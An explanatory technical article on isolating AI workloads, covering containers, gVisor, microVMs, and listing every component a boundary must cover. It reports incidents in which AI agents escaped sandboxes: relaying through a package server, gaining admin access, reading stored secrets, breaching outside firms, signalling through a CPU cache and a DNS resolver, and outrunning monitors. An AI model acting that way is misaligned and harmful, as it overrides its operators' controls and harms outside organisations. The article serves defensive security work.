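# Isolating a running AI model: what the boundary must cover beyond the container

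## What a container isolates and what it leaves shared

Isolating a running AI model means limiting what the model's software can reach, and what can reach or change that software. No single mechanism does this, so engineers combine restricted processes, virtual machines, network filters, access rules for staff, and checks on hardware and updates. Together, these controls form an isolation boundary, and the program inside it is called the workload.

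Many boundaries start from a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine they run on. The physical machine, with its operating system, is the host. Containers on one host all use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files, network connections and devices for every other program. Chandramouli (2017), in *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributed the spread of containers to fast development cycles, efficient use of hardware and good automation tools. Whether a container can hold a hostile program is a separate question that depends on what the container leaves shared.

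### Two workloads behind one request

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet to a chat service and asks for a chart of sales by month. The request goes to an inference server, the program that holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and computes its outputs. It usually computes them on accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips with their own memory, driver and firmware. The model outputs only text, which here includes a short program and a request to run it.

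Another piece of software, the agent loop, reads that output and passes the program to a sandbox, a restricted environment that runs code that a model writes or commands. The sandbox runs the program on the spreadsheet and returns the result. The agent loop adds the result to the conversation and calls the inference server again. The model then outputs either its answer or another request to run code.

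These pieces can run on separate machines. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two arrangements for its Claude models. On claude.ai, the company's chat service, model-written code runs in a container on separate infrastructure, and the container's filesystem lasts for one session. In Claude Cowork, a desktop product, the code runs in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, while the product calls the model over the network. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's agent loop inside the virtual machine too, but later moved the loop out because any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the whole product unusable. Code execution stayed inside, and Anthropic judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controlled which files and networks that code could reach.

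The inference server and the sandbox have almost opposite needs. An inference server runs code that its operator chose and can review. It holds the weights and the prompts of every customer it is serving, all of which need protection. It needs direct access to accelerators, runs for long periods, and has little reason to open connections to the internet.

A sandbox runs code that nobody has reviewed. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whether a malicious document misled the agent or the model made a mistake. A sandbox can usually do without an accelerator, and the operator can delete it when the session ends, but it often needs some network access, for instance to install software packages. Cutting off the internet entirely has little effect on an inference server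 but makes a coding agent much less useful. If reviewers ask whether "the model" is isolated without saying which workload they mean, they can therefore get a correct answer about the wrong one.

### How a Linux container works

A container is built from several kernel features. A program called the container runtime sets them up by making system calls, which programs use to request operations from the kernel. Three of the kernel features provide most of the isolation.

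**Namespaces** limit what a process can see. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own instance of it. Changes to the resource are visible only to processes in the same namespace. Linux has eight types, covering process IDs, mount points (which determine the visible filesystem), network devices and ports, user and group IDs, the hostname, communication channels between processes, clocks, and the root directory of control groups. Two containers on one host can each run a web server on port 80 because each has its own set of ports. A process can also have the administrator's ID inside its user namespace and an ordinary ID outside it.

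**Control groups** limit the resources a process can use. The Linux Programmer's Manual's *CGROUPS(7)* defines a control group as a collection of processes bound to a set of limits. Kernel components called controllers limit individual resources, such as memory, CPU time and the number of processes. Another controller can freeze every process in a group and resume them later. Groups can be nested, and a nested group cannot exceed the limits set above it. The main purpose of control groups, as Chandramouli explains, is to stop one process from starving the others on the host of resources. They can also restrict which devices a process may open, including accelerators. They do not limit which files a process reads or where it sends them.

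**System-call filters** limit what a process may ask of the kernel. Linux exposes a large number of system calls to every program, and most programs never use many of them. A bug in an unused call is still a bug that an attacker can try to exploit, so removing the call removes the opportunity. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* sets out how the Linux mechanism, seccomp, works:

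1. A process installs a filter, which is itself a small program. If the filter permits the process to start child processes, they inherit it.
2. At each system call, the kernel runs the filter on the number of the call and its arguments.
3. The filter returns an action. The kernel may execute the call, log it first, refuse it with an error, or kill the process.
4. Where several filters apply, the kernel takes the action that ranks highest in a fixed order, with killing the process at the top.

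System call filters cannot follow pointers, so they cannot inspect data that an argument refers to elsewhere in memory. This prevents a known attack in which a program swaps the data between the check and its use. However, a file's name reaches the kernel as a pointer, so a filter can refuse every attempt to open a file but cannot permit one name and refuse another. According to the Linux kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It is a tool for people who build sandboxes, and they need other controls to govern where information flows.

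Container runtimes add two more features to fill some of these gaps. Capabilities split the administrator's powers into separate permissions, so a network diagnostic tool, for example, can send raw packets without having the administrator's other powers. Linux security modules such as SELinux and AppArmor apply rules to particular files and processes, so they can block access to a single file.

### What stays shared

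All of these controls depend on the kernel they are supposed to protect. According to gVisor's security documentation, they shrink the area open to attack, but the workload can still make calls to the single kernel that enforces them. (gVisor is a sandboxing program that re-implements the Linux kernel's interface outside the kernel, so that the workload's calls go there first.) An attacker who finds a usable flaw in that kernel need not defeat namespaces, control groups and filters one by one. Google Cloud's documentation for its sandboxing service, *GKE Sandbox*, lists the possible results: a process escapes its container, the machine goes down, or a malicious tenant copies another tenant's data from memory or disk. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, removes this particular dependence.

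Containers also share the host's own software, including the container runtime. According to Google Cloud, the runtime often runs as a privileged user with access to most of the kernel's system calls. A flaw in it can be as serious as one in the kernel. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a container runtime on which many agent sandboxes depend. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's filesystem until a patch closed it. Although the flaw had nothing to do with AI, agent sandboxes built on runc inherited it.

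Container isolation does not fully cover accelerators. Chandramouli noted in 2017 that devices were among the resources that namespaces did not cover, and the eight namespace types in the current Linux manual pages still include none for devices. A control group can control whether a container may open a GPU, but it cannot give the container a private copy of the GPU's driver, which runs in the host's kernel and serves every container with access to the chip. Most sandboxes can avoid this exposure by having no accelerator, but an inference server needs one, so the workload that holds the weights also needs the broadest access to the host.

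Network services are easy to overlook because each container appears to have its own network. A network namespace provides separate devices and ports, but it does not determine which other machines the container may contact. That depends on the orchestration layer, the software that starts, places, connects and stops workloads across many hosts. The best-known example, Kubernetes, groups containers into units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, by default every pod in a cluster may communicate with every other pod, the traffic is unencrypted, and the service that translates names into addresses answers queries about the whole cluster. Google Cloud adds that an untrusted workload could reach other cloud services or the cluster's metadata. A Kubernetes "namespace" is an administrative grouping of objects in the cluster, unrelated to the kernel feature of the same name, so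 putting two tenants in separate Kubernetes namespaces does not by itself stop their pods from exchanging traffic.

Other systems create the container and replace it. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes the usual process. Developers package a program and its libraries into an image, test it, sign it and send it to a central store called a registry. The orchestration layer fetches the image, chooses a host and starts a container from a copy. To update the program, operators normally use automation to destroy the running container and start a new one from a new image, rather than alter it in place.

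Anyone who can write to the registry or give orders to the orchestration layer can determine what later runs inside the container without attacking the container itself. Access to the orchestration layer can also undo other controls, since according to the Kubernetes documentation, tenants who can modify each other's settings can change or disable every other kind of policy. Giving each tenant its own machines helps only partly, because the cluster's central interface remains shared and the kubelet, the management program on each machine, holds permissions that a skilled attacker could use to move to other tenants' machines.

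Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Before launching code execution on claude.ai, the company put most of its security work into network configuration, authentication between internal services, and orchestration. It reasoned that gVisor and seccomp had withstood capable attackers for years, while its own newer components around them had no such record. It later traced its most consequential incident to one of those components, a network proxy it had written. This is one company's account of its own systems, but the reasoning applies to anyone who surrounds a well-tested container with new code.

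### Three jobs of a boundary

People who call a workload "isolated" may have any of three jobs in mind. The controls for one do not necessarily serve the others.

Isolation is most familiar as a way to keep the workload from reaching out. Prasakis divides it into two directions, from the sandbox to its host and from the sandbox to all other machines. Controls in the first direction protect the host's files and programs. Controls in the second keep data from leaving and protect outsiders from an agent that attacks them. A sandbox can be strong in one direction and open in the other. For example, a virtual machine can be well isolated from its host but have an unrestricted internet connection.

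A boundary may also have to separate tenants, which are customers, teams or experiments whose workloads must not mix. How much separation they need depends on who they are. The Kubernetes documentation distinguishes teams within one organisation, who usually have some trust in each other, from the customers of a commercial service. Practitioners speak of "soft" and "hard" multi-tenancy, but these terms describe degrees of separation and have no agreed definitions. A claim of "hard" isolation can't be assessed without a list of the controls behind it.

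The remaining job is to keep the host's operator from reading or altering the workload. A company that runs its model on rented machines may want assurance that the cloud provider's staff, or an intruder with their access, cannot copy the weights. Namespaces, control groups and filters don't prevent this, because the kernel enforces them and the operator controls the kernel, so the protection has to come from hardware. Chandramouli described an early version, Intel's Software Guard Extensions of 2015, in which the processor keeps an application's code and data in a protected region of memory and encrypts whatever leaves it, so that even privileged system software cannot read it. Later designs extend this protection to entire virtual machines.

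Claude Cowork's virtual machine could send traffic only to destinations on an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could cause Claude to upload a user's documents through that service to someone else's account. The allowlist worked as a limit on destinations, since nothing went to an unapproved address, but it did not keep customers apart. Every Anthropic customer used the same approved address, and the proxy enforcing the list checked only the address. Anthropic changed the proxy arrangement so that requests to its service now pass only if they carry the credential issued to that virtual machine.

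What a boundary must cover became a pressing question in 2026, when laboratories reported that their models had reached real systems from test environments that should have been isolated. Prasakis recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

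## Listing every component that belongs inside the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a package server that OpenAI had deliberately connected to their sandboxes. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that the sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach shared services, and that a shared service can offer a path to the outside. A review that covered only the container and its direct connections would have missed this route. Before choosing controls, anyone who builds or judges a boundary therefore needs a list of components and a rule for deciding what belongs on it.

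### A membership test

A component belongs on the list if any of these statements is true:

- The workload can send to it, either directly or through other components.
- The workload shares it with another workload, and it is either hardware that both run on or a place where both can write.
- It can change the workload or the workload's restrictions.

"Send" includes requests to read a file. The sender chooses the file name and the time of the request, and both can carry data, so even a read-only service can let data out. "Change" includes altering code, settings, network rules and permissions, as well as starting, stopping or replacing the workload.

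The test is easier to apply as a directed graph, a diagram in which each component is a point and arrows join the points. A "can send to" arrow runs from A to B if A can make data of its choosing arrive at B. A "can change" arrow runs from A to B if A can alter B's software, settings or permissions. These two kinds of arrow also cover shared resources. If two sandboxes can both write to and read from one cache, "can send to" arrows run from each sandbox to the cache and back, so a path joins the sandboxes even without a network connection between them.

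Call the workload *w*. The list L then combines three sets:

- S contains every component at the end of a path of "can send to" arrows that starts at *w*.
- C contains every component from which a path of "can change" arrows leads to *w*, or to a control that restricts *w*.
- H contains every component that *w* shares with another workload.

In symbols, L = S ∪ C ∪ H. A component can be in more than one set, and those in both S and C deserve attention first. The workload can send data to these components and they control it, so one flaw there could let the workload loosen its own restrictions. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) recounts an example from OpenAI's 2024 documentation of its o1 model. During a security exercise, the model found a misconfigured interface for managing containers on the evaluation host and used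 it to start containers and read protected files. The interface was in both S and C because the model could send data to it and it could change what ran on the host.

Some designs keep S and C apart by putting a checkpoint between them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes one for AI agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The agent has no network route to the cluster's central interface. It sends requests to a gateway, and tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and carry out the requests it approves. A path from the agent to the cluster's controls still exists, but the operator can inspect each request. The central interface also enforces its own rules, which still apply if an agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway.

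The arrows have to show what is possible, which may differ from what the designers intended. Marchand and colleagues learned this while building SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether models can break out of containers. They placed one known weakness in each task and put the container inside a virtual machine for safety. During development, models found four escape paths the researchers had not planned. Two used default login credentials on the virtual machine, and another used a kernel flaw from a different task. The researchers disabled password logins, replaced the default keys and removed unneeded kernel features. Their list had been incomplete even though they were security specialists working with a small system they had built.

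Whoever draws the graph must decide whether to include everyone who can write text that an agent reads. Podala Narasimha points out that instructions hidden in log entries, web pages or support tickets can redirect what the agent does. On a strict reading, anyone who can write such text can change the workload, so the list would include whoever wrote any web page that the agent might open. Podala Narasimha avoids this by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and by requiring every control to hold anyway. Under that assumption, listing these people adds nothing, because the boundary already has to withstand the worst that the agent could do. The assumption suits a sandbox better than an inference server, because the operator relies on the server software to behave correctly and so needs to know everyone who can alter it.

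### Following the list through permitted services

An allowlist normally records which services a sandbox may contact, such as a package server, but not which machines those services may contact. The package server acts with its own network access and credentials, which are often much broader than the sandbox's. If code in the sandbox can misuse the server, it can use the server's access. OpenAI calls the result a transitive path, a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service.

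The server in the July incident ran Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and can fetch more from public registries. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents first wrote a file to it on April 20, which made it a place where separate workloads shared writable state. On May 12 an agent left a message there asking for a file that was missing from its evaluation. By May 26 agents were using the server as a relay to outside hosts, and by June 17 agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages through it. On June 26 they gained administrator access, and by June 29 they could run their own code on the server, so the graph's arrow from the agents to the server had changed from "can send to" to "can change".

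When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, it withdrew the shared credentials the sandboxes had used and blocked the flaw that had let ordinary readers become administrators. It later removed the server from its research code-execution service.

The path also continued beyond OpenAI. Agents stored data in a user's account on another company's service. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, had left open to the public, and used it to relay requests. Modal confirmed that its own isolation had held. Once a workload can send traffic to one outside machine that forwards it, the operator should assume that the workload can reach the rest of the internet.

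Services that seem too simple to matter can also give a model a way out of the boundary. A DNS resolver translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal OpenAI research model used a misconfigured resolver, which forwarded queries to the outside, to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and restricted DNS queries to approved domains and record types.

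The best evidence for tracing every permitted service is that OpenAI found vulnerabilities in almost all the services it kept after removing many others. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company cut connections after the July incident but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI then assigned AI agents to attack its own training environments, and the vulnerabilities they found gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI patched the software, tightened network restrictions and told the vendors.

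In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the routes existed but were difficult or conspicuous to use. OpenAI also tested its own systems, and Diario TI notes that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes. Even so, OpenAI had just suffered a serious escape and had chosen which services to keep, and it still found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

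In September, OpenAI had recommended a similar scope for testing. Its training guidelines, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, advise developers to attack "all services that the model could touch during training", including an internet cache. This is close to the set S if "touch" includes services the model can reach only through other services.

An operator can build the list in four steps:

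1. Write down every destination that the workload can reach under the rules actually in force, including destinations that it never uses.
2. For each destination, write down what that component can reach with its own connections and credentials.
3. Repeat until each path ends at a component that passes nothing on, or at one that somebody else runs.
4. Start again from the workload and trace the "can change" arrows backwards, including the arrows that lead to firewalls, permission systems and other restrictions.

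Outside suppliers have their own suppliers, so the backward search could continue indefinitely. A practical stopping point is the first component the operator does not run. The operator records that component as outside the boundary and decides what to check when something arrives from it.

### A worked example with thirteen components

Suppose a company runs a coding agent whose agent loop is inside the sandbox. The sandbox may contact four services: a package mirror, which keeps local copies of public software, a telemetry collector, a DNS resolver and an inference server. Everything else is blocked. Tracing the arrows produces this list:

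| Component | Relation to the sandbox | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Receives requests directly | The company |
| Telemetry collector | Receives logs and metrics directly | The company |
| DNS resolver | Receives queries directly | The company |
| Inference server | Receives prompts directly | The company |
| Public package registries | Reachable through the mirror | Outside |
| Results store | Reachable through the collector | The company |
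| Monitoring vendor | Reachable through the collector | Outside |
| Public DNS | Reachable through the resolver | Outside |
| Weights store | Reachable through the inference server | The company |
| Orchestrator | Can start, stop and reconfigure the sandbox | The company |
| Build pipeline | Can replace the sandbox's image | The company |
| Administrators' gateway | Lets staff alter the sandbox and its host | The company |
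| Driver supplier | Can change code in the host's kernel | Outside |

Including indirect destinations raises the count from four to nine, three of which are outside the company. Adding the four components that can change the sandbox makes thirteen, not counting the container and its host. The driver supplier is on the list even if the sandbox has no accelerator, because the host still needs drivers for its disks and network cards.

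The path in the graph from the sandbox to the weights store shows that the inference server is the only component between unreviewed code and the company's most valuable files. This does not prove that an attack is possible, since the sandbox cannot simply request the weights directly from the store, but a flaw in the inference server would matter far more than its place on the allowlist suggests. If other teams read the results store, code in one sandbox may also be able to plant false results that those teams then use.

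The company probably runs many sandboxes that all use the same mirror, collector, resolver and inference server. If so, those four components are in H as well as S. They are already on the list, but each one may connect the sandbox to every other sandbox.

Small design decisions can also create new paths. Suppose the orchestrator reads the collector's metrics to decide how many sandboxes to start. The sandbox supplies some of those metrics, so it can now send data to the component that controls it. The orchestrator now belongs to both S and C, even though nobody has edited the allowlist.

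The operator can remove components as well as protect them. The Stack quotes Keirstead, a critic of OpenAI's setup, who argued that an agent should request the packages it needs from operators or agents outside the sandbox, who should then place them in a read-only location. In the example, this would remove the mirror and the public registries from the sending side, leaving seven components plus whoever receives the requests. That person or agent still needs protection, because a request is a message and could be misleading. Keirstead also asked why egress was possible at all. He pointed to hardware data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, as standard practice in high-security tests.

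A longer list can be safer than a shorter one. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of its virtual machine, as described earlier. If the company in the example did the same, the sandbox would no longer contact the inference server directly. Its output would reach the server through the agent loop, which would become a tenth component on the sending side. However, the loop can restrict the size and form of what it passes on. Reviewers should therefore judge each arrow by what it can carry rather than count components.

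### What published lists include

Published accounts of containment for AI systems and containers disagree about which components belong inside the boundary. The table compares five of them on the six components that a plain container leaves out. "No entry" means that the work has no separate category or measure for the component, not that the component was judged safe. The five layers of Jarkas and colleagues (2025), who surveyed over 200 weaknesses in container software, are taken from the description by Marchand and colleagues.

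| Work | Orchestration | Storage | Accelerators | Administration | Telemetry | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarkas and colleagues' layers, from Marchand and colleagues | Yes, as a layer | No entry | Partly, in a hardware layer | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Marchand and colleagues' benchmark | Yes, 4 of 18 tasks | Partly, exposed host files | Excluded with other hardware | Partly, excessive permissions | Assumed absent | No entry |
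| Rashidi's survey of 39 papers | No entry | No entry | No entry | Partly, two papers on identity and credentials | Partly, one paper on audit records | Partly, one paper on plugin packaging |
| Podala Narasimha's framework | Yes, but trusts the control plane | Partly, the agent's stored memory | Excluded with the inference service | Yes, identities and approvals | Yes, logs as input and as evidence | Partly, fixed image versions and tool suppliers |
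| OpenAI's plan of August 2026 | Yes, through monitoring | Partly, shared services and caches | No entry | Partly, through monitoring of access | Yes, sensors and alerts | No entry |

Most of the differences come from each writer's purpose. Jarkas and colleagues classified flaws in container technology, so their layers follow the software from the orchestrator down to the hardware. A telemetry vendor is not part of that technology, so it has no natural place in the classification. Marchand and colleagues wanted a repeatable measurement of escape from a container to its host. They left out hardware side-channels because these need special equipment and timing conditions, and flaws in individual applications because these vary between installations. These reasons justify excluding something from a benchmark, but not from a real boundary.

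Podala Narasimha's framework is meant to protect a cluster from an agent with permission to manage it. It therefore covers identity, approvals and audit records in detail, but treats the model as an outside service that the agent contacts over the network. It also assumes that the Kubernetes control plane, the host's kernel, the gateway, the policy software and the identity provider are trustworthy. These are almost exactly the components that can change the agent's restrictions. An operator who adopts the framework can keep track of them by adding each one to the list and noting that the framework does not defend it.

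OpenAI wrote its plan after an escape and focused it on the ways out. The plan requires virtual machines for high-risk code, separates the sandbox's network controls from the cluster's, and isolates or replaces the services that remain reachable. It also aims to stop a workload from altering its own network boundary, which addresses the overlap between S and C. It covers administrators less thoroughly, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had separately reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or services hold all the time.

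The 2017 NIST guidance on containers, described above, covers the replacement of software more directly than most of the later works in the table. In the same year, Babcock and co-authors divided AI containment into seven subproblems. Marchand and colleagues mention three of them: information leakage, social engineering (manipulating people) and cyberattacks from inside the container. Because of social engineering, the list must include the staff who read a model's output, since the workload can send to them and they may be able to change its restrictions.

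Accelerators and updates have the weakest coverage in the table. Each of these works is mainly about hostile code trying to get out, and people who start from such code tend to trace its outgoing connections and may miss the drivers, firmware and model files that come in. Someone protecting an inference server could implement every measure that one of these works lists and still have no control over who supplies its GPU driver. Rashidi's survey shows a similar imbalance in research on coding agents. It includes six papers on permission systems and six on escape tests and other adversarial benchmarks, but only one on network egress.

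### Whether monitoring is part of the boundary

Monitoring components always pass the membership test. A telemetry collector receives data from the workload, and a system that can pause a run can change the workload. If a monitor only alerts people, those people also belong on the list because they can stop the run.

It is harder to settle whether monitoring should count as one of the boundary's controls. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and listed monitoring, model alignment and blocking safeguards alongside it. The July incident supports this view. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is retrospective, and OpenAI developed the system knowing what had happened.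 Keirstead told The Stack that proper monitoring of the sandbox would have revealed the escape the moment it happened.

The September DNS incident shows why an operator should not treat detection as a barrier. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the model's behaviour in under 15 minutes and that a person began to review it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Until then, monitoring did not limit what the model could reach.

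A reasonable rule is to count monitoring as a control only where it can stop the workload, and only from the point when it reliably does so. A filter that refuses a connection limits the workload from the start, but an alert that leads to a shutdown thirty minutes later limits only what happens after the shutdown. That may be too late to stop an agent from copying files to the outside, though it could be early enough for a long attack such as the one in July, which took weeks to develop.

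### Physical attack, denial of service and covert channels

The boundary must account for physical attack when the job is to protect the workload from other people. Someone who can open a server can replace a disk or attach a device, so a "can change" arrow runs from that person to everything on the machine. A company that wants to keep its weights from a cloud provider's staff must list everyone who enters the data centre or repairs the equipment. There is less reason to include physical attack when the job is to contain code in a sandbox, because the code can't touch the hardware. OpenAI's August plan has no measures on physical access, which is consistent with its purpose. A model might still persuade someone to act for it, a possibility that Marchand and colleagues exclude from their benchmark.

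Denial of service, the exhaustion of something that others need, matters most where tenants share machines. One workload can seriously harm another by using up its memory or its share of a service, even if no data crosses between them. Podala Narasimha includes this among the threats from agents, with the example of a repair process that restarts workloads repeatedly until it exhausts a quota or budget. A company with a single tenant may decide to tolerate such failures, but it should still investigate them. OpenAI discovered the misuse of its package server only after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable in early July, when the agents had been writing to it for about eleven weeks.

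Covert channels through shared hardware meet the test. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found that agents in separate environments could communicate through a processor's cache, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents communication across isolated tasks as a separate finding, alongside escapes from virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Such a channel connects a sandbox only to its neighbour, but everything the neighbour can send to then becomes part of S for both. Two sandboxes with different network permissions should therefore not share a processor unless the operator has decided that the channel between them is too slow, or the data too unimportant, to matter.

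## Separating the workload from its host and its orchestrator

A program that escapes its container gains access to whatever its host can reach, which may be far more than the host's own files. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19, as part of that month's incident, OpenAI's agents exploited a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine underneath their testing environment and gained full control of it. They then moved through connected systems until they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

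The host's operating system failed here, but most of the damage came from the permissions and credentials the host could use. A boundary therefore needs a strong barrier between the workload and the host, and an orchestration layer that gives an intruder few permissions and credentials if that barrier fails.

### Putting a second kernel between workload and host

Engineers have two main ways to stop a workload from calling the host's kernel directly. One is a user-space kernel, an ordinary process that does much of a kernel's work. The other is a microVM, which gives the workload a real kernel of its own. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest hosting providers typically use one of these, while many open-source agent tools still run in ordinary Docker containers for performance and compatibility.

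gVisor is the best-known user-space kernel. It handles a request from the workload as follows:

1. A program in the sandbox makes a system call, for example to open a file.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel acts on it.
3. gVisor carries out the call with its own code for files, memory, processes and networking.
4. If gVisor needs something from the host, it makes a system call of its own. A seccomp filter restricts gVisor to a limited set of calls.

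The workload therefore can't directly reach most of the host kernel's code. An attacker usually has to find a flaw in gVisor, and then another in how the kernel handles one of the system calls gVisor is allowed to make. A flaw in one of those permitted calls is still dangerous because all the sandboxes on the host depend on the same kernel.

A microVM relies on features of the processor that let several operating systems run side by side:

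1. A program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, creates a virtual machine with its own memory and a few simple emulated devices, such as a disk and a network card.
2. The virtual machine boots its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel.
3. The guest kernel handles the workload's system calls.
4. When the guest kernel needs to read from disk or send a packet, it uses an emulated device, and the monitor passes the request to the host.

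Firecracker is a monitor designed for this purpose. Prasakis notes that Amazon Web Services uses it to run customers' code in Lambda and Fargate. Kata Containers works at a higher level. It places each Kubernetes pod in a lightweight virtual machine, so operators can keep their existing container images and orchestration. Containers in the same pod share a guest kernel, so an operator should never put two tenants' containers in one pod.

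A microVM still leaves a few ways to attack the host. The Stack lists the interface of the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart), the virtual machine monitor, and the emulated storage and networking devices. A specialist interviewed for the piece said that microVMs make an escape substantially harder but not impossible, and that operators should prioritize secure sandboxes over performance.

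The security company Trail of Bits no longer considers a virtual machine sufficient for agents that are skilled at hacking (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). A useful virtual machine has to share resources with its host, because people need to see its screen and move files in and out, and the agent usually needs some network access. Trail of Bits says that for a long time these connections were not enough for an agent to escape. The objection applies most strongly to desktop virtual machines, which share screens and folders with their user. A server microVM with one emulated disk and no shared folders offers much less to attack.

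Operators can also combine these barriers. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes OpenAI's current design for Linux, which puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine and surrounds the physical server with firewalls and identity controls. A program that breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine.

### Costs in speed, compatibility and visibility

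gVisor and microVMs slow programs down in different ways. gVisor does not have to boot a machine, but it adds work to system calls, and Podala Narasimha notes the cost for programs that make many of them. A microVM must boot a kernel before it can do anything. After that, most system calls stay inside the guest and run at close to normal speed, although disk and network operations cost extra because they pass through emulated devices.

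In a simple model, each design adds a total delay of *s* + *nd*, where *s* is the extra time it needs to start, *n* is the number of system calls in a session, and *d* is the average extra time per call. If a microVM takes half a second longer to start than gVisor, and gVisor adds five microseconds more to each call, the two add the same delay at 0.5 ÷ 0.000005 = 100,000 calls. A short script that draws a chart may make fewer calls than that, while a large software build can make millions.

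The figures in this example are hypothetical, and real ones depend on the program, the hardware and the software version. Podala Narasimha reports no measured overheads, and Anthropic describes the overhead of its own designs without giving figures. An operator should time typical sessions under both designs before choosing.

Starting sandboxes in advance can spare users the wait for one to boot, but idle sandboxes occupy memory. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running code that models write, can keep a pool of sandboxes ready. Podala Narasimha advises operators to give each session a new sandbox and delete it afterwards, because a reused sandbox can carry data or malicious files from one user to the next.

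gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary software to work. A program that needs an unusual kernel feature may fail or behave differently. A microVM has fewer problems of this kind because it runs a real Linux kernel, but it needs hardware support for virtualisation, which some rented virtual machines do not provide. Each guest kernel also uses memory, which matters when one host runs hundreds of sandboxes.

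Stronger isolation can make a workload harder to monitor. Anthropic's business customers asked why their security software could not inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that confined Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. An operator moving from containers to microVMs should therefore expect to lose some monitoring from the host and arrange a replacement before the move.

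People also avoid sandboxes that are awkward to use. In an informal survey, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of people who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited most of the 80 respondents through his own contacts and university, so the figure is weak evidence about developers in general. The obstacles he identified included setup and file sharing, both of which a designer can fix.

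gVisor is a reasonable choice for many short tasks, such as calculations on an uploaded spreadsheet, because start-up takes up most of the total time and the programs rarely need unusual kernel features. A coding agent that compiles large projects is usually better off in a microVM. Code from a hacking test, or from a model whose behaviour is still uncertain, justifies a restricted container inside a microVM, even if a simpler design would be faster.

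Adding gVisor or a virtual machine affects how an inference server reaches the accelerators it needs. For many operators, the more useful first step is to keep inference servers and sandboxes on different hosts, so code that escapes a sandbox does not end up on a machine that holds the weights.

### Anthropic's choices for three products

Anthropic uses a different barrier in each of its three main agent products. The container that runs model-written code on claude.ai uses gVisor. This suits a service with many short sessions, where the main danger is that one customer's code reaches another customer's data or Anthropic's own systems. The drawback is that Claude cannot open files on the user's computer.

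Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine. At first it could read files without asking but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's restrictions (Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux), after which permission requests fell by 84%. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can read files and can write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default.

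This sandbox adds little delay because it shares the host's kernel. However, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether to enforce the restrictions, so a tired user or a misleading prompt can get that process to run a command without them. A better kernel would not fix this weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received three reports of flaws in code that ran before users had agreed to trust a project. Claude Code was processing project files too early, and Anthropic changed it to wait for consent.

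Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for it. The virtual machine has its own kernel, files and list of processes. On the user's computer, it can access only the workspace the user selects and Cowork's configuration folder. Administrators can make a shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A link in an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must follow each link before it checks whether the location is allowed.

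In Cowork's original design, no component had the authority to lift the restrictions for a single command. Anthropic later moved some locally installed tools out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed to communicate with programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other user-installed software, and administrators decide which to permit. The virtual machine limits what Claude's code can do directly, but not what a permitted tool can do on its behalf.

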